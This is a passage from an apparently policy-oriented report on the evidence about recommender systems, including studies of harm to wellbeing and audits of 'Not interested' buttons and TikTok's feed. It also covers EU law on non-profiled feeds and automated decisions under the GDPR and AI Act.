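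A third jury verdict against Meta, in September, concerned what Facebook told users about privacy and content moderation, and has little to do with recommenders. It led to a $25 billion penalty in October, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Meta plans to appeal that as well.

Settlements have ended some of the other cases before a jury could decide them. In August Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. It also agreed to put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. In October it settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression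 trial* (2026).

The Los Angeles verdict is the most relevant one here, but it concerns one woman, K.G.M. Jurors in a civil case decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and they do not have to estimate how many other people the product harms. The verdict form also covered the design and operation of Instagram as a whole, so jurors could have answered yes because of the notifications or the beauty filters. The verdict therefore does not establish that the recommender alone would have harmed her.

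### How researchers can isolate the recommender

To show that a recommender affects wellbeing, researchers need to change the ranking while leaving the rest of the app alone, and then measure how people feel. Most studies do only one of these:

| Method | Isolates the ranking? | Measures wellbeing? |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts that behave in different ways | Yes | No |
| Surveys matched with what people saw | No | Yes |
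| People stop using the app | No | Yes |
| People get a different ranking | Yes | Yes |

Test accounts provide good evidence of the rabbit-hole mechanism. For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International used automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and lingered on videos about mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos TikTok showed them were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as it showed to accounts that had shown no such interest. The accounts differed in what they watched, so the recommender must have caused most of the difference. The effect on real teenagers may be smaller, because they may get bored or stop watching, while the automated accounts lingered on every relevant video.

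In October 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta study that surveyed 1,149 teenagers who used Instagram and matched their answers with their feeds. Those who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app saw more content that Meta's researchers considered close to promoting eating disorders. It made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. The researchers said they could not establish cause and effect. The feed may have made these teenagers unhappy, or they may have been unhappy already and spent longer on such posts.

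The second explanation would still be a concern for an operator, because it would mean that the recommender gave three times as much of this material to the people most likely to suffer from it, as in the example of the 1% who lose 50 units.

### What happens when people leave

Court documents that Horwitz reported on in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and later said the method was flawed because participants' expectations had influenced their answers. The objection is fair, since participants know they have stopped using Facebook, but it applies to every experiment of this kind.

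The better evidence comes from experiments run before the 2020 American election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. Relative to the one-week group, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

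These effects are small on average and may be concentrated in particular groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. All the participants were adults, so the experiments provide little evidence about the children in the court cases.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the recommender. Someone who leaves Instagram also loses the notifications, adverts, messages and friends' holiday photos, and gains time for something else. Any of these changes could account for the improvement. The experiments give a rough estimate of the net effect of the whole app, including any benefit from the recommender.

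### Null results from changing the ranking

Experiments that changed only the feed mostly found no effect on wellbeing. Neither Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings nor the X experiment showed one, and the drop in anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured was probably brief. These results count against the idea that today's rankings make the typical adult much unhappier.

These results are much weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority than about the average user. Suppose a different ranking would improve the wellbeing of 1% of users by a full standard deviation, a large change, and do nothing for everyone else. The average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that, and Stray and colleagues had 9,386 in total. The alternative rankings also were not designed to interrupt a long run of videos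 about dieting or despair.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In late 2021, TikTok developed a change to its algorithm meant to break up repeated videos about subjects such as depression, loneliness and self-harm. It introduced the change in early 2022 but withheld it from about 10% of American users, an estimated 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement. These details come from a confidential company report that Bloomberg obtained and from a lawsuit by New York state, which Biometric Update describes in *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*.

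One member of that group was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's internal review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, or over 500 a day. About 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke the company's rules (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). According to the review, the protection had not taken effect on his account "by design".

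These facts show that a recommender can deliver extremely repetitive content to someone in danger, even when it chooses each clip through an ordinary, automatic, low-stakes decision. The 90% of videos that did not break the rules would have passed an item-by-item check. The facts do not prove that the feed caused his death, because one person's history cannot show what would have happened with the protection in place.

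Comparing the 15 million with everybody else could have shown whether the repetition harmed people, since both groups used the same app and had the same notifications and videos available. TikTok's report instead described a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure effects on daily users and other key figures, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Razkrili dokumente*. New York also alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave some users a button that was supposed to reset their recommendations but did nothing, and compared their viewing time and the advertising revenue with those of users whose button worked. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that it routinely tests how well features work in real conditions.

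This case shows how an operator can misuse a long-running comparison group. Withholding a protection from some people is easier to defend if nobody yet knows whether the protection works, and if the operator measures the harm it is supposed to prevent, includes no more people than the test needs, and ends the test as soon as the answer is clear. To detect the average change of 0.01 standard deviations in the earlier example, TikTok could have withheld the safeguard from about a hundredth as many users, excluded children and asked the rest how they felt. After reviewing the boy's account, the company recommended leaving far fewer people unprotected, and for a shorter time.

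## Do feedback buttons and opt-outs let users correct the system?

When nobody at the grocery shop checks a suggestion, the customer is the last person who can reject it. But declining one tin of cat food does not stop the shop from suggesting another tomorrow. An operator that relies on users to correct its recommender has to give them controls that pass five tests:

- People can find the control.
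- They use it.
- The system does what they asked.
- The effect lasts until they change their minds.
- Using the control carries no penalty.

A weakness in one test limits the value of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users know about a button, those users press it for a fifth of the items they don't want, and 80% of presses take effect. Only 8% of unwanted items then lead to a correction (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Making every press take effect would raise that to 10%, while telling everyone about the button would raise it to 16%.

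### How rarely people press the button

TikTok users reach the "Not interested" button by opening the "Share" menu or holding a finger on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues suspect that some users never find it. The best figures on how often people use such buttons come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of data from 27,000 Kuaishou users in spring 2022 and found that about 29% pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video during the month.

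Even the people who did use the buttons used them very little:

| Share of videos the user rejected | Share of users who rejected any |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 25.1% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 10.9% |
| 1% or more | 3.9% |

The median user in this group watched 4,623 videos during the month. A user who watched that many and rejected one in 1,000 pressed a button fewer than five times. Only about 1% of the original sample rejected at least one video in 100.

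These figures don't show that people were happy with the rest of what they saw. Both buttons take several taps to reach, and many users probably just skip what they dislike. Kuaishou could not easily have identified the unwanted videos from viewing time, because people watched about the same proportion of the videos they rejected as of those they didn't. Button presses therefore give the operator information that viewing time doesn't, but they are rare.

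The button was more popular among the 34 people whom Li and colleagues interviewed, 21 of whom had used "Not interested". But they were active users, most of them under 26, and they were describing everything they had ever tried, not just what they had done in a single month. Twenty said they ignored or swiped past posts to tell the system they weren't interested, which one of them called the quickest method. One woman avoided the button because she feared that a video many people rejected might not reach those who needed it. Another used it only for recommendations she "deeply detested".

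Many found other ways to train their feeds. Nineteen searched for a new subject so that the system would register it, and 14 deliberately clicked on the kind of post they wanted more of. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One of them got a large number of AI videos after watching a couple about OpenAI, and saw fewer when he came back from a break. Another talked loudly about subjects she liked, hoping that the app was listening.

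Interviewees' choice of method depended on their goal. When they wanted to remove inappropriate content, they used a button or setting in 10 of the 12 cases that Li and colleagues counted. When they wanted more variety, they used searches, skips and other indirect methods in 24 of 29 cases. This is probably because users can reject a video with "Not interested" but can't use it to request something new.

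### What does "Not interested" mean?

Suppose the customer who bought cat food for a neighbour presses "Not interested" on a tin of tuna cat food. The shop could stop suggesting that tin, that brand, all cat food or all pet products. If it hides only the tin, the customer will see the chicken flavour tomorrow and think the button is broken. If it hides all pet products, a customer who only dislikes that brand will also stop seeing dog leads.

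Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) found that YouTube's feedback controls prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations. The study used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. Mozilla then looked for later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing the video from the user's watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

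YouTube responded that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This is a fair reason to limit what the button does, but it doesn't help users who believe they have rejected a topic. Some of Li and colleagues' interviewees had the same experience on Chinese platforms. One found that "Not interested" removed closely related posts but left somewhat related ones, so she used the button less. Two said they had to press it several times before they noticed a change.

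Showing users a video they have already rejected is harder to excuse, because any reasonable interpretation of "Do not recommend" rules it out. This happened to about 8% of the Kuaishou users who had rejected something. New York alleges that TikTok gave some users a reset button that did nothing. If true, that would be a worse failure, because the company would have known that the button did not work.

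A control that accepts instructions in plain language could remove some of the ambiguity. A customer could write "no cat food, but keep showing me dog leads", and one interviewee who liked fashion but not every style could have said which styles she meant. The operator would still have to decide what to do when somebody asks for no dieting videos and then watches one to the end. It would also have to test whether the feed follows the instruction, as with a button.

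### The TikTok audit

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether user feedback changes TikTok's feed as intended and how long the change lasts. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones because most earlier audits had used the website, which for a long time lacked many of the app's features.

A fair comparison requires accounts with the same history. The researchers recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok while it played videos, altered the data to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a trial, four accounts cloned this way received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

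The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. An AI model decided whether each video was about the topic by reading its description, its hashtags and the uploader's profile, and it agreed with the majority of four human raters about 95% of the time. Each run had three phases:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the "For You" feed, watching those about the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds.
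2. Four clones of this account each went through 200 more videos. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video about the topic and then pressed "Not interested".
3. One of the skipping accounts and one of the pressing accounts went back to watching the topic for another 200 videos. The other two carried on rejecting it.

The researchers did this five times for each topic, making 15 runs:

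| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic videos out of 200, account with no interest in the topic | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Topic videos out of 200, account that watched the topic | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| Runs in which "Not interested" worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

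The feed adapted quickly to a new interest. An account that watched sports betting content saw about 30 times as much of it as an account that didn't.

Skipping a topic's videos and pressing "Not interested" both reduced how often the topic appeared at first. A separate experiment on cooking used two accounts for each behaviour and 400 videos per pair. The accounts that kept watching cooking saw 122 cooking videos (30.5%), those that skipped saw 64 (16%), and those that pressed "Not interested" saw 19 (4.75%). This last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 main runs, with no significant difference in the other five.

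The effect often disappeared when an account started watching the topic again. After skipping, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs. After "Not interested", it returned in five. (The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether cooking and fitness had two returns each or two between them, and the table assumes two each.)

These counts probably miss some smaller returns. The researchers counted a return only if the account that had gone back to the topic saw significantly more of it, at 99% confidence, than the account that kept rejecting it. With 200 videos per account, even 24 topic videos against 10 would narrowly fail a two-sided test of that kind.

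It isn't always a fault when a topic the user rejected returns to the feed, since somebody who takes up cooking again may be glad to see recipes. But somebody who is trying to give up gambling may watch a few betting videos on a bad evening, and a feed that treats this as a change of mind makes it harder to quit. The European Commission has provisionally found that TikTok's button loses its effect after a while, which raises the same concern.

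For subjects such as gambling and dieting, it is safer for an app to treat "Not interested" as an instruction that stands until the user withdraws it, regardless of viewing time. Some people would forget what they had blocked, so the app should let them see and edit a list of blocked subjects.

The audit probably overstates how well the button works for ordinary users. Its accounts pressed "Not interested" on every topic video they saw, which was about one video in 21 in the cooking experiment. On Kuaishou, only about 4% of users who rejected any videos rejected as many as one in 100. But the topic may have been harder to remove from the test accounts' recommendations than from real people's, because the accounts never developed a new interest that could have replaced the old one. Kaplan and colleagues say that their results do not contradict users who find the button useless, since a statistically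 significant change may still be smaller than a user expects.

### Getting more from a few presses

De Toni and colleagues propose a way for an operator to use rare presses to limit unwanted recommendations for everyone. The method, called conformal risk control, works with any existing recommender and does not require retraining it. The operator, or the user, chooses a limit $\alpha$ (the Greek letter alpha) on the average share of recommendations that people reject, such as 1%. A filter then removes every item whose score is below a threshold $\lambda$, and the method uses past data to find the right threshold:

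1. The operator sets aside records from $n$ users that include the items they rejected.
2. For each possible threshold, it works out which items would have stayed on each user's list and what share of them the user rejected. The average of these shares is $\hat{R}(\lambda)$.
3. It chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term is a safety margin that covers the case where the next user, whose reactions nobody knows yet, rejects everything. With records from 999 users and a limit of 1%, the average share in the records can be at most about 0.9%. With 99 users it has to be zero, and with fewer than 99 no threshold can meet the limit.

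If its assumptions hold, the method guarantees that a new user will on average reject no more than $\alpha$ of the recommendations. It makes three main assumptions:

- New users and their requests resemble those in the records. A change in people's tastes can break this assumption.
- A stricter threshold never increases the share of rejected items. This can fail, because if a user rejects one item out of four and the filter removes one of the other three, the share rises from 25% to 33%. The operator can repair the problem by judging each threshold by the worst share that it or any stricter threshold produces.
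- People reject what they do not want. The method counts an unwanted video that somebody silently skips as acceptable.

The last assumption is the weakest, because people rarely use the buttons. If users reject only one in 50 of the videos they don't want, a guarantee that they will reject at most 0.1% of recommendations still allows up to 5% to be unwanted. An operator could make the guarantee more meaningful by asking a random sample of users about individual videos, as Meta did with its survey on Reels.

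The guarantee also covers only the average across users. If 99 users out of 100 reject nothing and one rejects everything, the average rejection rate is still 1%. De Toni and colleagues suggest calculating a separate threshold for each person who has given enough feedback, but most people have given very little.

A strict filter can also leave too little to show. If the highest-scoring item is the one the user would reject, raising the threshold removes every other item first. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already seen and not rejected. In tests on data from 5,657 Kuaishou users, this kept the share of rejected videos within the chosen limit, provided users had watched at least part of the replacement videos the first time. Without that condition, the share exceeded the limit because some people rejected a video only when they saw it again.

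In the tests, the ranking also became less accurate as the limit became stricter, and users saw more repeats. People who rejected many videos raised the threshold for everyone, so the filter was stricter than necessary for other users. De Toni and colleagues tested the method only on the Kuaishou data because they know of no other public dataset that records this kind of feedback, so it is unclear how well the method would work elsewhere.

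### The right to a feed without profiling

Some people don't want to correct a profile one video at a time. They want a non-profiled feed, which is ordered without a profile of the user, for example by date. Two articles of the Digital Services Act deal with this choice. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, and CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* describe what they require:

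- Article 27 requires online platforms to be open about how their recommenders work. Where users have a choice between ways of ordering content, its third paragraph requires platforms to let them select and change their preferred option directly and easily.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders.

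Neither article requires a platform to make the feed without profiling the default or sets a standard for how well a "Not interested" button must work.

Meta offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, but according to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, it hid them behind a logo, and the apps returned to Meta's own feed every time the user opened them. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the chronological feed 3,650 times a year.

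Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure for provisional orders because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. The District Court ruled in its favour on 2 October 2025.

Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* sets out the court's reasoning. Users deliberately select a non-profiled feed, so it makes no sense to treat moving to another part of the app as a deliberate decision to undo that choice. The court held that the "choice fatigue" caused by having to choose repeatedly interfered with users' autonomy. It found breaches of Articles 27 and 38, and of Article 25, which prohibits dark patterns (designs that manipulate users or make it harder for them to choose freely).

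The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands:

- The apps and websites had to remember a user's choice of feed, including after the user moved to another section or closed and reopened the app.
- The choice had to be directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page and in the Reels sections of both services.

Meta had argued that any order should apply only until the election. It also said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that the order would therefore have expired before Meta made any of them.

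The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) gave Meta more time by suspending enforcement until 31 December, accepting that the changes were complex and that Apple and Google would have to approve the new apps. It issued that decision on 28 October, the day before the election, so voters had no enforceable right on election day to a feed that stayed as they had set it. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the first ruling, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

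Meta withdrew its main objections shortly before the appeal hearing and said it would raise them in full proceedings instead. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mostly with urgency and penalties in its final judgment of 10 March. It upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Bits of Freedom had also complained that the small arrow beside "For You", which leads to Instagram's other feed on iPhones, was too obscure, but the court decided that users would recognise it as a menu.

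At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum of €10 million after disobeying for 100 days and would owe nothing more under this order. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* gives Meta's 2025 revenue as about $201 billion, so the company takes in €10 million roughly every half hour. Meta complied anyway, perhaps because openly defying the order would have led to larger penalties elsewhere.

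Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reconsider the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri wrote about it. If Bits of Freedom wins, the ruling could influence how other countries apply Articles 27 and 38. Meta could return Dutch users to the design it uses in the rest of the EU if it wins.

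### What people lose by opting out

Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the chronological feed lost direct access to features such as Instagram's private messages. A user might put up with profiling to keep in touch with friends, and the operator could mistake this for a preference for the profiled feed. The Dutch case settled, for now, that the choice must be easy to find and must last. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether Meta may make users who choose the chronological feed lose this access, because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific claim about it.

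A feed with no data about a user will inevitably match that person's interests less well. Three of Li and colleagues' interviewees turned off personalisation, either for privacy or to avoid becoming addicted, and all three turned it back on because the feed had become much less relevant. One said he had used the app much less in the meantime, which could count as a success for someone worried about addiction.

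An operator can tell whether losing a feature is a necessary result of opting out or a penalty for it by asking whether the feature needs a profile. Ranking by interest needs one, but a button that opens private messages doesn't, so removing the button is a penalty.

There is little evidence on how many people choose a non-profiled feed when they can. Of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment, 24% were already using the chronological feed. That seems high for an option that isn't the default, but the participants were active American users who had agreed to join a study. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research that would cover how often people switch to non-profiled feeds and use other controls.

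Low use of a control would be hard to interpret. If only 2% of Instagram users chose the chronological feed, the other 98% might prefer Meta's feed, might not know they had a choice, or might have given up after the app reset their choice. An operator should therefore not count low use as evidence that its recommender suits people until the control has passed the other four tests.

### Off switch or off by default?

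The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and apply to many more businesses, including online shops and games, than the Digital Services Act does. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

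The European Union has proposed that services let users switch off infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications unrelated to their own activity, and rewards or penalties that depend on how often they use the service, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026). Users could also switch off persistent messages in which a chatbot simulates a personal relationship. They could turn these features off one at a time or all together, but services could still leave them all on by default.

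The dispute is mainly about adults, because the KIDS Act would ban such features for minors on social media, video platforms and companion chatbots. Neither proposal is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Companies could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

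Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, presented the proposal as giving consumers more choice and control. Critics say it leaves the work to the people it is meant to protect, an argument Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. In February, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for features to be off by default if they encourage people to spend time or money.

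The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports similar objections from members of the European Parliament. The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until users explicitly agree to them, and non-personalised recommendations to be the default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

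The default matters because most people leave settings alone. Suppose 10% of users ever change the autoplay setting. If autoplay starts on, 90% of users keep it. If it starts off, 10% have it. Turning it on by default therefore gives autoplay to nine times as many people, but neither figure measures how many users want it.

The case for an off switch is that adults can decide for themselves and many like these features. If the features were off by default, services could also keep asking users to turn them on, as websites do with cookies, and cause the choice fatigue that the Amsterdam court objected to. A law requiring that default would have to limit how often a service may ask.

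The case for having features off by default is stronger when they work by keeping people from making a decision. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer does something, and the people who find it hardest to stop are probably the least likely to look for the setting that turns it off. TikTok's screen-time reminders have the same weakness because they are easy to dismiss. Meta's August settlement with American states limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram by default, according to Dagens PS.

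One way to decide whether autoplay should be on or off by default is to choose the setting whose mistakes users are more likely to notice and correct. People who want autoplay will notice when a video ends and nothing follows, and they can turn it on with one tap. People whom autoplay keeps awake may not connect their tiredness with a setting, so this test favors leaving autoplay off by default.

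The same reasoning gives weaker support for making non-personalised recommendations the default, as the Social Democrats propose. Users would notice a duller feed, but they might not notice other changes, such as the increase in posts from untrustworthy sources that Facebook users saw when they switched to a chronological feed in 2020. Before changing the default, a platform could randomly assign new users to start with a personalised or non-personalised feed, make switching equally easy in both groups, and ask users a few months later whether they were satisfied. If nearly everyone kept the feed they started with, the platform could no longer claim that users had chosen their feed.

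## When does a recommendation become a decision about access to information or opportunity?

A customer who turns off the grocery shop's suggestions can still search the whole catalogue and find any yoghurt in stock. But a job seeker on a site with 5,000 vacancies cannot read them all and depends on the 20 on the first screen. If the most suitable vacancy is ranked 3,000th, nobody has rejected the job seeker, but they will probably never apply for it.

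### Five tests for the line

Whether a recommendation becomes a decision about access depends partly on how much the outcome matters to the person and partly on how easily they can find the alternatives. A bad song wastes three minutes, while missing out on a flat can leave a family in a worse one for years. A bookshop that suggests one guide to heart disease instead of another is dealing with a serious subject, but it isn't deciding the customer's access to information, because they can easily find the other guide.

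Another test is whether the person knows what the system left out. Grocery customers know that the shop sells bread even if the first screen shows none. Job seekers don't know about a vacancy that nobody has shown them, so they can't complain, and the site's operators get no sign that anything went wrong. But an omission that people can't see can also be harmless, as when a playlist leaves out nearly every song.

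It also matters whether people can find the missing item another way. A search box works well for people who know what to type. It helps a nurse who wants another nursing job more than a nurse who would enjoy training hospital staff to use new software but has never heard of that job.

Being able to look elsewhere helps less when many people and services depend on the same recommendation system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three property sites has a 30% chance of ranking a suitable flat too low for a tenant to find. If the sites make their errors independently, a tenant who checks all three misses the flat 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three buy their ranking from the same supplier, the tenant may miss it 30% of the time, and so will every similar tenant in the city.

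The last test is whether the system makes suggestions, which the user must accept, or takes actions, which go ahead unless somebody stops them. This distinction doesn't measure the stakes. A video feed acts when it starts the next clip, which hardly matters, while a job site only suggests openings, but its choice of which ones to show can affect a person's opportunities.

A recommendation comes closest to a decision about access when the outcome matters and the person is unlikely to find the omitted item any other way. An error can do more harm if users can't see the omission, because it can then last for years, or if they all depend on one system, because it then affects all of them.

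### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR banned certain automated decisions or gave people a right they had to invoke. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, ruling that Article 22 is a ban by default (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of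 view and contest the decision.

A recommender comes under the ban only if it makes a decision, makes it without human involvement, and affects somebody seriously enough.

Most recommenders easily meet the condition that decisions be fully automated. Their engineers choose weights and filters in advance, but that doesn't count as human involvement. The food delivery company Foodinho argued that its system was not fully automated because employees had set its parameters by hand, and the Italian data protection authority rejected the argument. Simple software can also meet the condition. Mike cites a Finnish ruling that a lender made automated decisions when it used an age limit to exclude credit applicants.

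Whether a recommender makes a "decision" is less clear. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argued before the SCHUFA ruling that the word should cover recommendations that lead to a particular result for somebody. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by adding a person at the end of the process, even one with no real influence. They acknowledged that this reading seems to make "solely" redundant.

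SCHUFA only calculated credit scores, and banks decided on the loans. The court still held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score largely determines what the bank does.

When a job site's software selects 20 vacancies from 5,000, the user makes the final choice among those 20, but even a careful user has not reviewed the software's selection. Being able to refuse bad vacancies on the list does not protect the user from missing good ones that the software left out.

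### How serious must the effect be?

Europe's data protection authorities define "similarly significant" in guidelines they revised in 2018. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or, at the extreme, to exclude or discriminate against them. Decisions about credit, health services, employment and education can qualify.

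Most targeted adverts do not affect people seriously enough to qualify. The guidelines give the example of an online fashion shop that aims its adverts at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. An advert may qualify if the company tracks people across websites and devices, or if it exploits what it knows about their weaknesses. For example, somebody in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees adverts for high-interest loans may take out a loan and get deeper into debt. The same software may therefore make decisions that are trivial for most people but serious for a few.

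The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has since applied this reasoning to recommenders. Its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), issued for public consultation, state that showing someone specific content could in some cases be a decision under Article 22. Economic and social effects can be enough, even if there is no legal effect. Recommenders for housing and job offers are among the draft's examples of systems that deserve particular attention.

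In its response to the consultation, Meta accused the EDPB of misapplying Article 22 to the ordinary operation of recommenders and warned that the draft would require human review of automated safety functions on an impossible scale. The warning about scale is weaker for job recommendations. If a job site relies on a contract or explicit consent, it has to provide human intervention for people who want it, but a person does not need to approve each listing. If one in 1,000 of a site's million users asked for a review each month and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 250 hours a month, which is less than two full-time employees work.

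### One hidden vacancy or two hundred

Mike draws the line differently from the EDPB. He distinguishes "transactional non-selection", in which a system fails to connect a person with a particular opportunity, from "positional assessment", in which it assesses the person in a way that affects their future opportunities. His example of non-selection is a job posting that a site does not show. He considers this reversible and therefore outside Article 22, but he thinks moving a person down a ranking can fall within it.

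The distinction comes largely from cases about drivers and couriers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's automatic allocation of rides did not affect drivers seriously enough to fall under Article 22, because the economic effects were brief. It reached the opposite conclusion about automatic fines at Ola, another ride-hailing company, because they changed drivers' contractual rights. The Italian data protection authority applied Article 22 to Deliveroo's ranking of couriers. A courier's rank determined their access to the busiest and best-paid hours, even though no single shift mattered much.

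For one vacancy, Mike's view is persuasive. Suppose a job seeker has a 1% chance of getting any suitable job they apply for. Missing one vacancy costs them very little. But if the site has classified them as unsuitable for management and hides 200 such vacancies over a year, they lose 200 chances. The probability that at least one application would have succeeded is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

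This assumes the chances are independent, which they are not if the same weakness puts off every employer. Still, a pattern of omissions can matter a great deal even if each one is trivial. Mike argues that regulators should consider the cumulative effect of automated steps. His example is recruitment software that keeps whole categories of applicants from reaching a human reviewer.

The two views are therefore compatible if the law applies to the profile that causes the omissions. When a vacancy drops off the page because the site received 50 newer ones, the omission is temporary and incidental. But a profile that keeps management jobs away from someone for a year is a judgment about that person, even if the site has never told them about it.

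### Will Article 22 change?

Article 22 still applies in its original form, but the European Commission has proposed loosening it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

The member states seemed less enthusiastic. An early compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position.

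### The AI Act and the list of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment and essential services, whereas the GDPR's test is how a decision affected a particular person. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

Ordinary recommenders for songs, groceries or videos are not on the Act's high-risk list, though they remain subject to its general bans, such as the one on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The list's employment section includes systems intended for recruitment, specifically including those that place targeted job advertisements. If a company used similar ranking software to sell biscuits and to advertise vacancies, only the second use would be high-risk.

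In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The final Act, adopted in 2024, left them out, and its recitals refer instead to the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risks. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote. A feed designed to keep people watching isn't intended to do that, so it would normally fall outside that entry even if it shifted their opinions, as X's algorithm did in the 2023 experiment.

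The word "intended" also makes job adverts hard to classify. A recruitment company's software for placing them is clearly on the list. But a social network's general advertising system delivers adverts for shoes and holidays as well as jobs, so its operator may argue that recruitment is not its intended purpose.

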